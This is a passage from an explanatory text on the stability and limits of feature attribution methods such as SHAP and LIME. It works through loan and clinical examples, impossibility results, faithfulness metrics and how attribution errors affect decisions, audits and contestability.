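Zhu and colleagues explain diabetes predictions for two patients, giving each feature's score a range that allows for two extra records. For a patient whom the tree classed as non-diabetic, blood glucose scored 0.137 in absolute value (range 0.133 to 0.141) and body mass index scored 0.130 (0.122 to 0.135). These ranges overlap, so either feature could rank first, but both are well above the range for age, which reaches only 0.073. A doctor could safely name glucose and body mass index as the two main factors without ranking them. For the second patient, glucose scored 0.357, and every other feature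 scored much lower.

Two features with overlapping ranges may still be unable to swap ranks, because the extremes of their ranges may require different new records. Zhu and colleagues note that a range for the difference between the two scores would be a better test. The ranges also leave out any change in the tree's splits, so they can understate the effect of full retraining.

### When a changed explanation is correct

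Suppose the lender retrains the loan model on newer data and the formula becomes

$$f' = 0.10 + 0.26L + 0.12U + 0.12UH$$

The applicant's risk is still 0.60. The exact scores, measured against the same clean record, are now 0.26 for late payments, 0.18 for card use and 0.06 for short history. Late payments have replaced card use as the leading reason. The new explanation is correct because the new model gives late payments more weight.

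Linearity provides a direct way to check such a change. With the same applicant and background,

$$\phi(f') - \phi(f) = \phi(f'-f)$$

so the change in the attribution is itself the attribution of the difference between the models. Here that difference is $0.06L - 0.06U$, which gives +0.06 for late payments, −0.06 for card use and zero for short history. If the software samples the same feature orders for both models, much of the sampling error cancels. In this example a single order gives the exact change, even though it may give the wrong scores for each model separately. The lender also has to keep the old background for this comparison, because retraining often brings a new customer file and with it a new set of background records.

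The old explanation is still the right one for decisions the old model made. An applicant who was refused last year and asks why should hear about card use. An applicant who plans to reapply also needs to know about late payments, because the new model will assess the next application.

Attributions can describe the new model correctly even if borrowers haven't changed. Late payments may have become a better predictor of default, or the training algorithm may have produced a different, equally accurate model. The lender can investigate by retraining several times on the old data with different random seeds. If late payments rank above card use in a fifth of those models, the same change in ranking in one model trained on new data is weak evidence that borrowers' behaviour has changed.

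## What a stable attribution still cannot show

If a lender gave every applicant the same list of attribution scores, the list would stay the same after any rerun, corrected record or retrained model, but applicants would learn nothing from it. Being faithful to the model is not enough either. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that an "explanation" that repeats the model's prediction is perfectly faithful but useless.

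Exact Shapley values contain more information than that, because they depend on the model's outputs for many inputs. But even a stable, exact attribution can be a poor guide to what would happen if a feature changed, which features a decision depended on, and whether the decision was wrong, all of which people use attributions to judge.

### Same score, opposite effects

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a user can infer from a feature's score how the output would respond to a change in that feature. Their theorems cover every attribution method with two properties:

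- **Completeness.** This is another name for the efficiency axiom.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

The theorems also require a sufficiently rich class of models. For any model in the class, there must be others that match it near the applicant but continue differently further away, along a few straight-line pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Some background records must also lie outside the neighbourhood of interest.

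A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose the feature is the share of a card limit that someone uses. The applicant's value is 50 per cent, while half of the background records have a value of 10 per cent and the other half 90 per cent. The table gives the predicted risk under four models, each of which is linear between the listed points.

| Model | 10% | 40% | 50% (applicant) | 60% | 90% | Score for card use |
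|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score, which is the prediction of 0.30 minus the average of the outputs at 10 and 90 per cent. Models A and B therefore give card use the same score, but reducing card use to 40 per cent lowers the risk under A and raises it under B. Models A and D give identical outputs for card use between 40 and 60 per cent, but their scores differ.

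The general argument follows the same steps.

1. Choose any behaviour near the applicant and any score.
2. Leave the model unchanged near the applicant, and adjust its outputs further away until the background average produces the chosen score.
3. Do this for two opposite behaviours, such as rising and falling, using the same score for both.
4. Any rule that uses only the attribution must now treat the two models alike. If it answers "rising" with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ for the rising model and $1-q$ for the falling one.

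The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if someone ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. Adding features does not change this, because the construction can use models that depend on only one feature. By linearity and completeness, that feature gets the same score it would get in a one-feature model, and all the others get zero.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for every model in the class, but a rule could still work well for most of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied how often the sign of a score is wrong in a simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. With $n = 2$, an input of $x = 1$, and a background with mean zero and mean square 0.6, the slope at the input is $2a - 1$ and the score is $0.4a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 per cent of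 the time.

### Recourse and spurious features

*Recourse* means changing something about yourself to get a different decision. An applicant who hears that card use raised their risk will likely try to use less of their limit. Under model B, a small reduction would instead raise their predicted risk.

A *spurious feature* is one that the model should ignore, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. A developer who looks for large scores to find such features, and takes a score of zero as reassurance, can be misled. Card use has a score of zero in model D, although small changes in it affect the output, and a positive score in model C, although small changes in it have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results, an inference that is unsafe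 without further evidence.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested both uses on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained 20 test records per network. They found the right answers by varying one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recording the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

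The tests favour local methods because they concern small changes, while SHAP compares the applicant with background records that may be very different. Some of SHAP's errors may also have come from estimation, since the tabular tests used 100 background records and 500 coalitions. The results still matter for lending, because applicants who ask what to change often mean small changes.

### Assumptions, simpler models and direct queries

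An attribution is more useful when the user knows something else about the model. Suppose the user knows that a risk model is linear, and income scores +0.04 for an applicant who earns 30,000, compared with an average of 50,000. Dividing the score by the difference of −20,000 gives a coefficient of −0.002 per thousand, so raising income by 10,000 would lower the predicted risk by 0.02. Even with a linear model, someone could misread the positive score as meaning that higher income raises the risk.

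Günther and colleagues studied how simple a model has to be for an explanation to be *informative*, meaning that it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. Exact marginal SHAP values are uninformative in this sense if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for records that share at least one value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can keep those SHAP values the same while matching any predictions on a finite set of records that share no value with the applicant, because it can put these records in leaves too small to contain any record that does.

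If the tree's depth has a known limit, SHAP becomes informative. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it cannot match an arbitrary set of predictions and also produce any required SHAP values. But an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model's behaviour only in a tiny region, so it may not answer the applicant's question. Additive structure does not make SHAP informative without a limit on complexity, since Günther and colleagues proved the same negative result for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth.

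Many questions are easier to answer by running the model on the changed input. To find out whether using 40 per cent of the card limit would lower the applicant's predicted risk, the lender needs only one new model evaluation, far fewer than a SHAP explanation usually takes.

Answering a question about a whole range takes more model evaluations. Suppose the lender knows that changing card use by one percentage point never changes the risk by more than 0.01. Testing 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60 per cent would then reveal any effect larger than 0.01 between 50 and 60 per cent. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a similar result for randomly chosen test points. Knowing this limit does not make SHAP reliable for such questions, because the models in their impossibility proof can satisfy it too.

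The number of evaluations needed to test a model directly grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. Trying every combination of five values for each of ten features would take almost 10 million evaluations. Direct testing therefore works best when someone has a specific change in mind.

### Can an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one?

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva argued that even exact Shapley values can be wrong about which features a prediction depends on. They consider sets of features that guarantee the prediction, meaning that the output stays the same as long as these features keep the applicant's values, whatever values the others take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set from which nothing can be removed without losing the guarantee, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

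*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two binary features. The model's output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it is 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$. The input to explain is (1,1), and all four inputs are equally likely in the background distribution.

Keeping $x_1$ at 1 guarantees the output, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The Shapley calculation gives the opposite impression:

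| Order | Average output at each step | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0.75, 1, 1 | +0.25 | 0 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0.75, 1.25, 1 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Shapley value | | 0 | 0.25 |

The contributions of $x_1$ cancel out. Someone who changed $x_2$ because of its higher score would see no change in the output, while changing $x_1$ would raise the output to 1.5.

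Later papers extended the argument. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of features. Because these models are discrete and many real ones vary smoothly, Létoffé and colleagues extend the argument to examples with continuous inputs and outputs, including one with a limit on how fast the output can change. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) also makes the argument about models with such a limit.

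Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that cites its "demonstrated effectiveness", its contribution to discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Their examples prove that SHAP can rank features misleadingly, but not that it commonly does so in trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how many functions have the problem.

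The disagreement also comes from two different meanings of importance. Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and an average among the features, and in the example $x_2 = 1$ raises the average output when $x_1$ is unknown. Relevance concerns what guarantees this particular prediction. In the loan example, with the earlier cut-off of 0.45, late payments and high card use together guarantee a refusal, because the risk is 0.48 with a long credit history and 0.60 with a short one. Short history is therefore irrelevant to the decision, although its Shapley value for the risk is 0.06.

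*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function, and Létoffé and colleagues use the same approach. A coalition is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the loan example, late payments and card use then each score one-half for the refusal, and short history scores zero. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests a wider family of measures derived from the Shapley value as possible remedies.

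The corrected scores are never negative, so they do not separate features that raised the risk from those that lowered it. Checking a guarantee over all possible inputs usually requires access to the model's internals, so the model-agnostic version checks only a sample. A different sample could include an exception and change the scores.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the new rankings with those from the SHAP package on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. Average overlap ranged from 0.84 on the iris data, which has four features, to 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. Since the two methods measure different things, low overlap does not show which is better for a given purpose.

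### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Testing which explanation best matches the model may not settle such disputes. Researchers call this match *faithfulness* and have proposed many ways to measure it, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

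They prove this with a four-feature model that gives the input a score of 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They apply three measures to three attributions:

- **Infidelity** compares each feature's attribution with the drop in the model's score when that feature alone is removed, and averages the squared differences.
- **Sufficiency** keeps only the two highest-ranked features and measures how far the model's score falls. A small fall is better.
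- **Comprehensiveness** removes those two features and keeps the rest. A large fall is better.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution does best on each measure. The table has no sampling error, so more computation would not resolve the disagreement. The first attribution perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features reduces the score from 20 to 1, because those two do little without the others.

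Shanklin and colleagues compared eight measures of faithfulness in detail. The measures differ in which altered inputs they use, which model response counts in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. Some test whether the scores predict changes in the output. Others test whether the output depends on the top features, or whether those features are enough to support it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should be faithful to the model, but that this requirement is incomplete because a list of scores does not specify which claim about the model it makes. Whoever uses the list has to choose that claim and justify the choice.

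A stable attribution can still fail to show which single change would most reduce an applicant's risk score. In one example of a refused credit application, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice listing the two largest attributions gives delinquency and enquiries as the reasons. But correcting either credit history or card use would remove the full 4, more than correcting either delinquency or enquiries.

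Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would therefore attribute none of the penalty to either factor, while Shapley values would split it between them. A lender has to decide whether the reasons it gives applicants should divide responsibility for the score among the factors or identify the most useful corrections.

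### Evidence that a decision was wrong

In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, nothing would prompt an applicant whose card use had been misreported to check it. More generally, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that standard explanations rarely give people good grounds for overturning a decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a loan refusal can be wrong. The applicant might in fact have repaid the loan, or the lender might have misjudged the probability of repayment for people with the applicant's features and so refused someone its own cut-off would have accepted. The applicant can rarely prove the first kind of error when the lender decides, because nobody yet knows whether they would repay. Explanations could only help with the second kind if they showed an error in this applicant's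 decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues find that at best they reveal an error somewhere among similar feature values.

Suppose the true probability of repayment equals a single feature $x$, which runs from 0 to 1, and the lender approves anyone with a predicted probability above 0.5. The model predicts $2x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $2 - 2x$ beyond it.

Suppose an applicant whose true probability is 0.20 gets a prediction of 0.40 and is refused. A counterfactual explanation shows that a similar applicant, whose true probability is 0.26, would get a prediction of 0.52 and be approved. The refusal is right and the approval is the mistake, though the refused applicant may reasonably object that two such similar people should get the same decision.

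LIME can expose a different kind of error. For someone at $x = 0.60$ it gives a slope of −2, although the true probability rises with $x$, so the model is clearly wrong about the direction. But everyone within 0.1 of this person still gets the right decision, because both the predicted and true probabilities are above 0.5. Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar oddity in German credit data, where a decision tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. This is good evidence of a flaw in the model, but it doesn't show which of the two decisions is correct.

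They reach the same conclusion about anchors, rules that describe when the model's decision stays the same. They consider a Shapley-based alternative even less suitable because it relies heavily on predictions for records very different from the applicant's.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose stronger evidence, some of it from model multiplicity. If retraining with different random seeds produces 100 equally justified models, and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse, then at least 30 must be wrong. The lender's model may not be among them, since all 70 refusals could be correct. But the split shows that the decision depended partly on chance, and the lender would need a reason to trust its chosen model over the others.

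An applicant can challenge a refusal more directly by pointing to an incorrect entry in their record. In the loan example, correcting a wrongly recorded late payment lowers the risk from 0.60 to 0.40, which is below the cut-off of 0.45. An applicant who can prove the mistake can therefore show that the lender's model would have approved them. Correcting the length of their credit history instead would lower the risk only to 0.48, so the refusal would stand. An attribution might suggest which entry to check first, but only running the model on the corrected record shows whether the error changed the decision.

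Applicants may also have relevant evidence that was not in the model's inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues compare such an applicant to a student accused of cheating who produces earlier drafts and a version history. The lender cannot enter this evidence into a model that has no feature for it, so a person has to judge whether it changes the probability enough to reverse the decision.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) also find counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to detect errors in data. They propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access, though they acknowledge it could expose a company's proprietary information. Limiting the number of queries would reduce that risk, and an applicant who suspects one wrong entry needs only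 one query.

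## When instability changes a decision

A change in an attribution matters in practice only if someone acts differently because of it. The loan applicant's exact scores, computed against the lender's whole customer file, are 0.204 for card use and 0.200 for late payments. About a third of 100-row background samples reverse that order. Some lenders could safely ignore the reversal, while others would give the applicant the wrong advice because of it.

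Instability is likely to do harm when four conditions hold together:

1. Someone acts on a part of the output that varies, such as the leading feature, the sign of a score or whether a score passes a cut-off.
2. The margin is small compared with the variation. Two rival features may have similar scores, or one score may be close to zero.
3. The action depends on one run about one person.
4. No other check would catch the error before it has consequences.

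A few reruns are enough to estimate how close the margin is. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between two features' exact scores, and let $s$ be the standard deviation, across runs, of the difference between their estimated scores. If the errors are roughly normal, a single run puts the features in the wrong order with probability

$$P(\text{wrong order}) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(-z)$ is the chance that a normal variable falls more than $z$ standard deviations below its mean. For the loan applicant, $\Delta$ is 0.004 and $s$ is about 0.0086 with 100 background rows. The formula gives 32 per cent, close to the exact figure of 33. If the gap were twice as large as $s$, the probability would be about 2 per cent. The analyst should calculate $s$ from the difference within each run, because the errors in two scores often move together.

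If a caseworker also tests the named reason on the model in nine out of ten cases before writing to the applicant, the chance of sending the wrong reason falls further, from 33 to about 3 per cent.

A reversal also does little harm if acting on either feature leads to the same decision. Clearing the late payments would lower the applicant's predicted risk from 0.60 to 0.40, and reducing card use would lower it to 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.45, either change gets the applicant approved. With a cut-off of 0.35, the attribution is just as unstable, but only reducing card use leads to approval, so an applicant told about late payments first could spend months clearing them and still be refused.

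People who use only the sum of the scores can also ignore most of the variation. Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP both make the scores add up to the prediction minus the background average, whichever coalitions they draw. A new background sample does change the sum, typically by 0.006 for this applicant, whose scores sum to 0.473.

The same conditions apply when the target changes, but reruns cannot measure that variation. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, changing the comparison group changed the leading block for 32 per cent of declined applicants. A lender has to compute the attribution under each comparison group it considers reasonable and check whether the action changes.

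### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies which differences between explanations they cared about. Twenty-one said the set of top features, typically the top five to ten, was the most critical information they relied on. Nineteen cared about the signs of the scores, 18 about the order of the top features, and 16 about the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Only one thought scores from different methods were directly comparable.

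Almost all of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues therefore defined six measures of agreement. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only the shared features that have the same position in both. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. If one explanation ranks the loan features as card use, late payments and short history, and another swaps the first two, feature agreement for the top two is 1 and rank agreement is 0. Pairwise rank agreement over all three features is two-thirds.

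"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on data about criminal defendants (COMPAS), loan applicants, news articles and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some people. On the news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much better on images divided into regions, where they shared 95 per cent of their top features.

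Feature agreement can look high by chance when a dataset has few features. COMPAS has seven, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two lists of five from those seven share at least three features, and two random lists share 71 per cent of their features on average.

Sampling error explains little of the disagreement between methods. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing noticeably, and on COMPAS they gave Kernel SHAP all 128 coalitions. The methods mostly disagree because they compute different quantities. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, while a Shapley value compares the person with background records.

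Sarpong and Commey propose a short procedure for investigating a disagreement:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and reference records.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these all match.

Practitioners often choose between conflicting explanations less systematically. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. Participants said that 68 per cent of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7 per cent for a method that multiplies gradients by inputs. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and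 another third how well the explanation matched their intuition.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving the disagreements and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, therefore represents 12 of these 14 people. Measuring faithfulness may not resolve the disagreements, because *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that faithfulness metrics also conflict with each other on tabular data.

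Intuition is a weak check on an unstable attribution. Developers can spot an absurd top-ranked feature, but when card use and late payments nearly tie, either looks plausible in first place. Intuition can also lead them to reject a correct explanation that reveals a real fault in the model.

### Do explanations change clinical decisions?

If explanations barely influence decisions, unstable ones should do little harm. Several clinical experiments support this argument, at least on average.

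In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose drug doses for 16 patients each. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI system's suggested doses, or the AI doses with a list of important features. The AI suggestion alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres per hour, compared with 85 when it came with an explanation. For the second drug, the average shift was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings did not predict whether they followed the explained advice.

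Three smaller experiments measured accuracy in stages, first without AI, then with its advice, and finally with both advice and an explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses in 40 cases.

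| Experiment | Measure | No AI | AI advice | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal age, 10 clinicians | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Insulin dose, 8 clinicians | Average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

Adding the explanation made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in any of the three experiments. But the samples were small, and in the insulin experiment the explanation reduced the error about as much as the advice had. The explanations also differed. The fetal-age system showed similar images from its training data, the brain-scan system used SmoothGrad, and the insulin system used a variant of Shapley values that includes interactions.

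Averages can also hide large effects on individuals. In the fetal-age experiment, adding explanations raised one clinician's agreement with the model from 49 to 98 per cent and lowered another's from 97 to 69 per cent. Some clinicians became less accurate. Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit.

These experiments mostly test whether adding an explanation helps. To test whether unstable explanations do harm, researchers need to change the explanation while keeping the advice the same. In ten cases, He and colleagues did this by shuffling which contribution belonged to which feature, without telling the clinicians. The benefit they had measured with the unshuffled explanations shrank or reversed, and junior clinicians were especially vulnerable.

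That result shows that the content of an explanation can matter, but it is limited evidence about the effect of ordinary variation between reruns, because shuffling all the contributions is a much larger change than swapping two nearly equal features. The measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence, so it does not show how much the doses themselves worsened.

How a hospital presents the scores may matter too. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP or the result alone. An error in the SHAP ranking could have more influence if a hospital turns the leading features into a persuasive clinical narrative than if it shows them in a bar chart.

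Clinicians can catch many errors by using the chart and their own judgement, and the treatment often stays the same when two features swap ranks. Instability is more dangerous when the top-ranked feature determines the next test or drug. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, participants favoured SHAP by default and more detailed explanations for questionable or high-stakes predictions. But Hwang and colleagues found that explanations of confident predictions can also be unstable.

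The argument that explanations have little influence is also weaker for people who receive no other advice. A doctor can follow a recommended dose and ignore the explanation, but a declined applicant who wants to do better next time may have only the explanation to guide them.

### What people do when they notice an inconsistency

People often become more cautious when they notice that an explanation contradicts itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones, but that people relied less on the wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

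Inconsistent explanations can also make people too cautious. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants relied less on answers with inconsistent explanations, even when the answers were correct. They asked follow-up questions 43 per cent of the time when explanations were inconsistent, compared with 22 per cent when they were consistent, and spent about a third longer on each question.

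These studies used written explanations with visible contradictions. Someone who sees the results of only one SHAP run gets a consistent list of scores, with no sign that another run would have ranked the features differently. Showing the variation would give them a reason to check, but it might also lead them to distrust a correct prediction.

Showing a range of values in an explanation does not necessarily discourage people from relying on an AI. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that counterfactual explanations with a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those with a single value had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when participants could not see key features. The ranges did not describe sampling error, so researchers would have to test error bars on SHAP scores separately.

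### Debugging, advice and fairness audits

A developer looking for faults can usually tolerate a noisy attribution, because it is only a lead to follow up. If a hospital's watermark ranks highly in the attribution for an X-ray, the developer can remove the watermark and rerun the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation methods.

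Missing a fault is the bigger risk, since nobody follows up a feature that doesn't appear. Suppose the watermark reaches the top three in 60 per cent of runs. A developer who examines one prediction once has a 40 per cent chance of missing it. If the developer examines ten affected predictions and the errors are independent, the chance of missing it every time is about 1 in 10,000. But if all ten explanations use the same unrepresentative background sample, the watermark could be missing from every list.

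*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* trains models so that different explanation methods agree more. This could make later explanations more consistent, but it produces a different model, and agreement on that model is no evidence about which explanation of the original was right.

Advice to loan applicants on what to change often meets all four conditions. The applicant receives one explanation, acts on the leading feature and cannot run the model. The lender should test a change directly on the model before recommending it, because rerunning the explanation is not enough on its own.

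In a fairness audit, whether instability matters depends on what would make the auditor act. An auditor might flag a model if a sensitive feature's average attribution score exceeds 0.05. An estimate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.01 is clearly above that limit, but an estimate of 0.052 with the same standard error could fall below it in the next run. An auditor who needs to know whether the model treats two groups differently should also compare the groups' approval and error rates, which do not depend on the attributions.

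*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) studied 92,000 explanations and concluded that a party that controls the explanation process can influence its output. An auditor therefore needs to choose the settings independently, or at least agree on them before seeing the results.

Stable and correct information can also mislead an auditor. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), online participants received explanations with different amounts of accurate material that did not help them judge a model's fairness. The fullest version included histograms of a candidate's feature scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The extra material led to unjustified support for highly discriminatory models. Rerunning an explanation until it is stable would not prevent this, so an auditor should ask only for evidence that bears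 on discrimination.

### Averages over many people

Averaging attributions over many people removes some errors and leaves others. Suppose the estimated score of a feature for person $r$ is

$$\hat\phi_r = \phi_r + b + B + e_r$$

where $\phi_r$ is the correct score. The fixed error $b$ comes from drawing the background from the wrong population. $B$ comes from the particular background sample that everyone shares, and $e_r$ is that person's own sampling error. Treating the shared errors as equal for everyone, the expected squared error of the average over $n$ people is

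$$b^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of $B$ and $e_r$. Only the last term shrinks as the number of people grows. If the software draws new background rows for each person, the background-sampling errors become independent too, and the formula becomes $b^2 + (\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_e^2)/n$.

The table gives the typical error of the average (the square root of the expected squared error) for $\sigma_B = 0.01$ and $\sigma_e = 0.02$. The last column adds a fixed error of 0.03 from using the wrong population.

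| People in the average | One shared background sample | New sample for each person | New samples, wrong population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0224 | 0.0224 | 0.0374 |
| 100 | 0.0102 | 0.0022 | 0.0301 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 0.0300 |

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have the same record as the example. If one sample of 100 rows is used for all of them, their average scores still have a one-in-three chance of ranking late payments above card use. If each applicant gets a new sample, that ranking is very unlikely, because the gap of 0.004 between the average scores is almost 15 standard errors. Both procedures take the same number of model evaluations.

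If the lender also sends out the individual explanations, drawing a new background sample for each applicant could give two identical applicants different reasons. A shared sample avoids this and can also help with comparisons between groups. In a linear model, an error in the background average shifts everyone's attribution for a feature by the same amount, so it cancels when an auditor subtracts one group's average from another's. Interactions between features can keep the errors from cancelling completely.

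Many importance charts average the absolute scores, so positive and negative errors no longer cancel. A feature whose true score is zero for everyone, estimated with normal errors of standard deviation 0.02, gets an average importance of about 0.016 however many people the analyst includes. Averaging several runs for each person before taking absolute values reduces this bias.

The people in the data may also be too few or unrepresentative. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* warns that its SHAP rankings may be sensitive to sampling variation because they come from a small group of patients at one hospital. Five clinicians rated the explanations on seven questions, with average ratings between 3.60 and 4.60. These ratings suggest the rankings were understandable and plausible, but they do not show that another group of patients would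 produce the same rankings.

### Reporting and rerunning in proportion

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It covers the following:

- the model and the output explained
- the features, including any grouping
- the reference records
- the value function
- the method of sampling coalitions
- the axioms that the attribution satisfies
- the computing budget, random seeds and uncertainty
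- a check that the attribution responds to the model or its training data, for example by randomising the model's weights
- a measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- known weaknesses in the setting

In one example, a tree model predicts default from 14 features, and TreeSHAP explains its predictions using 1,000 reference records from the training data. The example reports "no sampling error", which is true of the coalitions because TreeSHAP handles them exactly. But if the 1,000 records are a random sample from a larger training set, a different 1,000 could change the scores. A report should list the error from sampling coalitions separately from the error from sampling reference records.

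Of the ten items, an applicant needs to know only the comparison group and whether the leading reasons were clearly separated. The lender can keep the rest on file with the model version.

Before treating a change as meaningful, an analyst should measure how much the scores vary when only the seed changes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this variation while studying how sorting numerical features into bins affects explanations. Its main comparison used 3,240 SHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations. LIME's scores changed while the fit of its linear model stayed almost constant, so an analyst should rerun the explanation even when the fit is good or unchanged.

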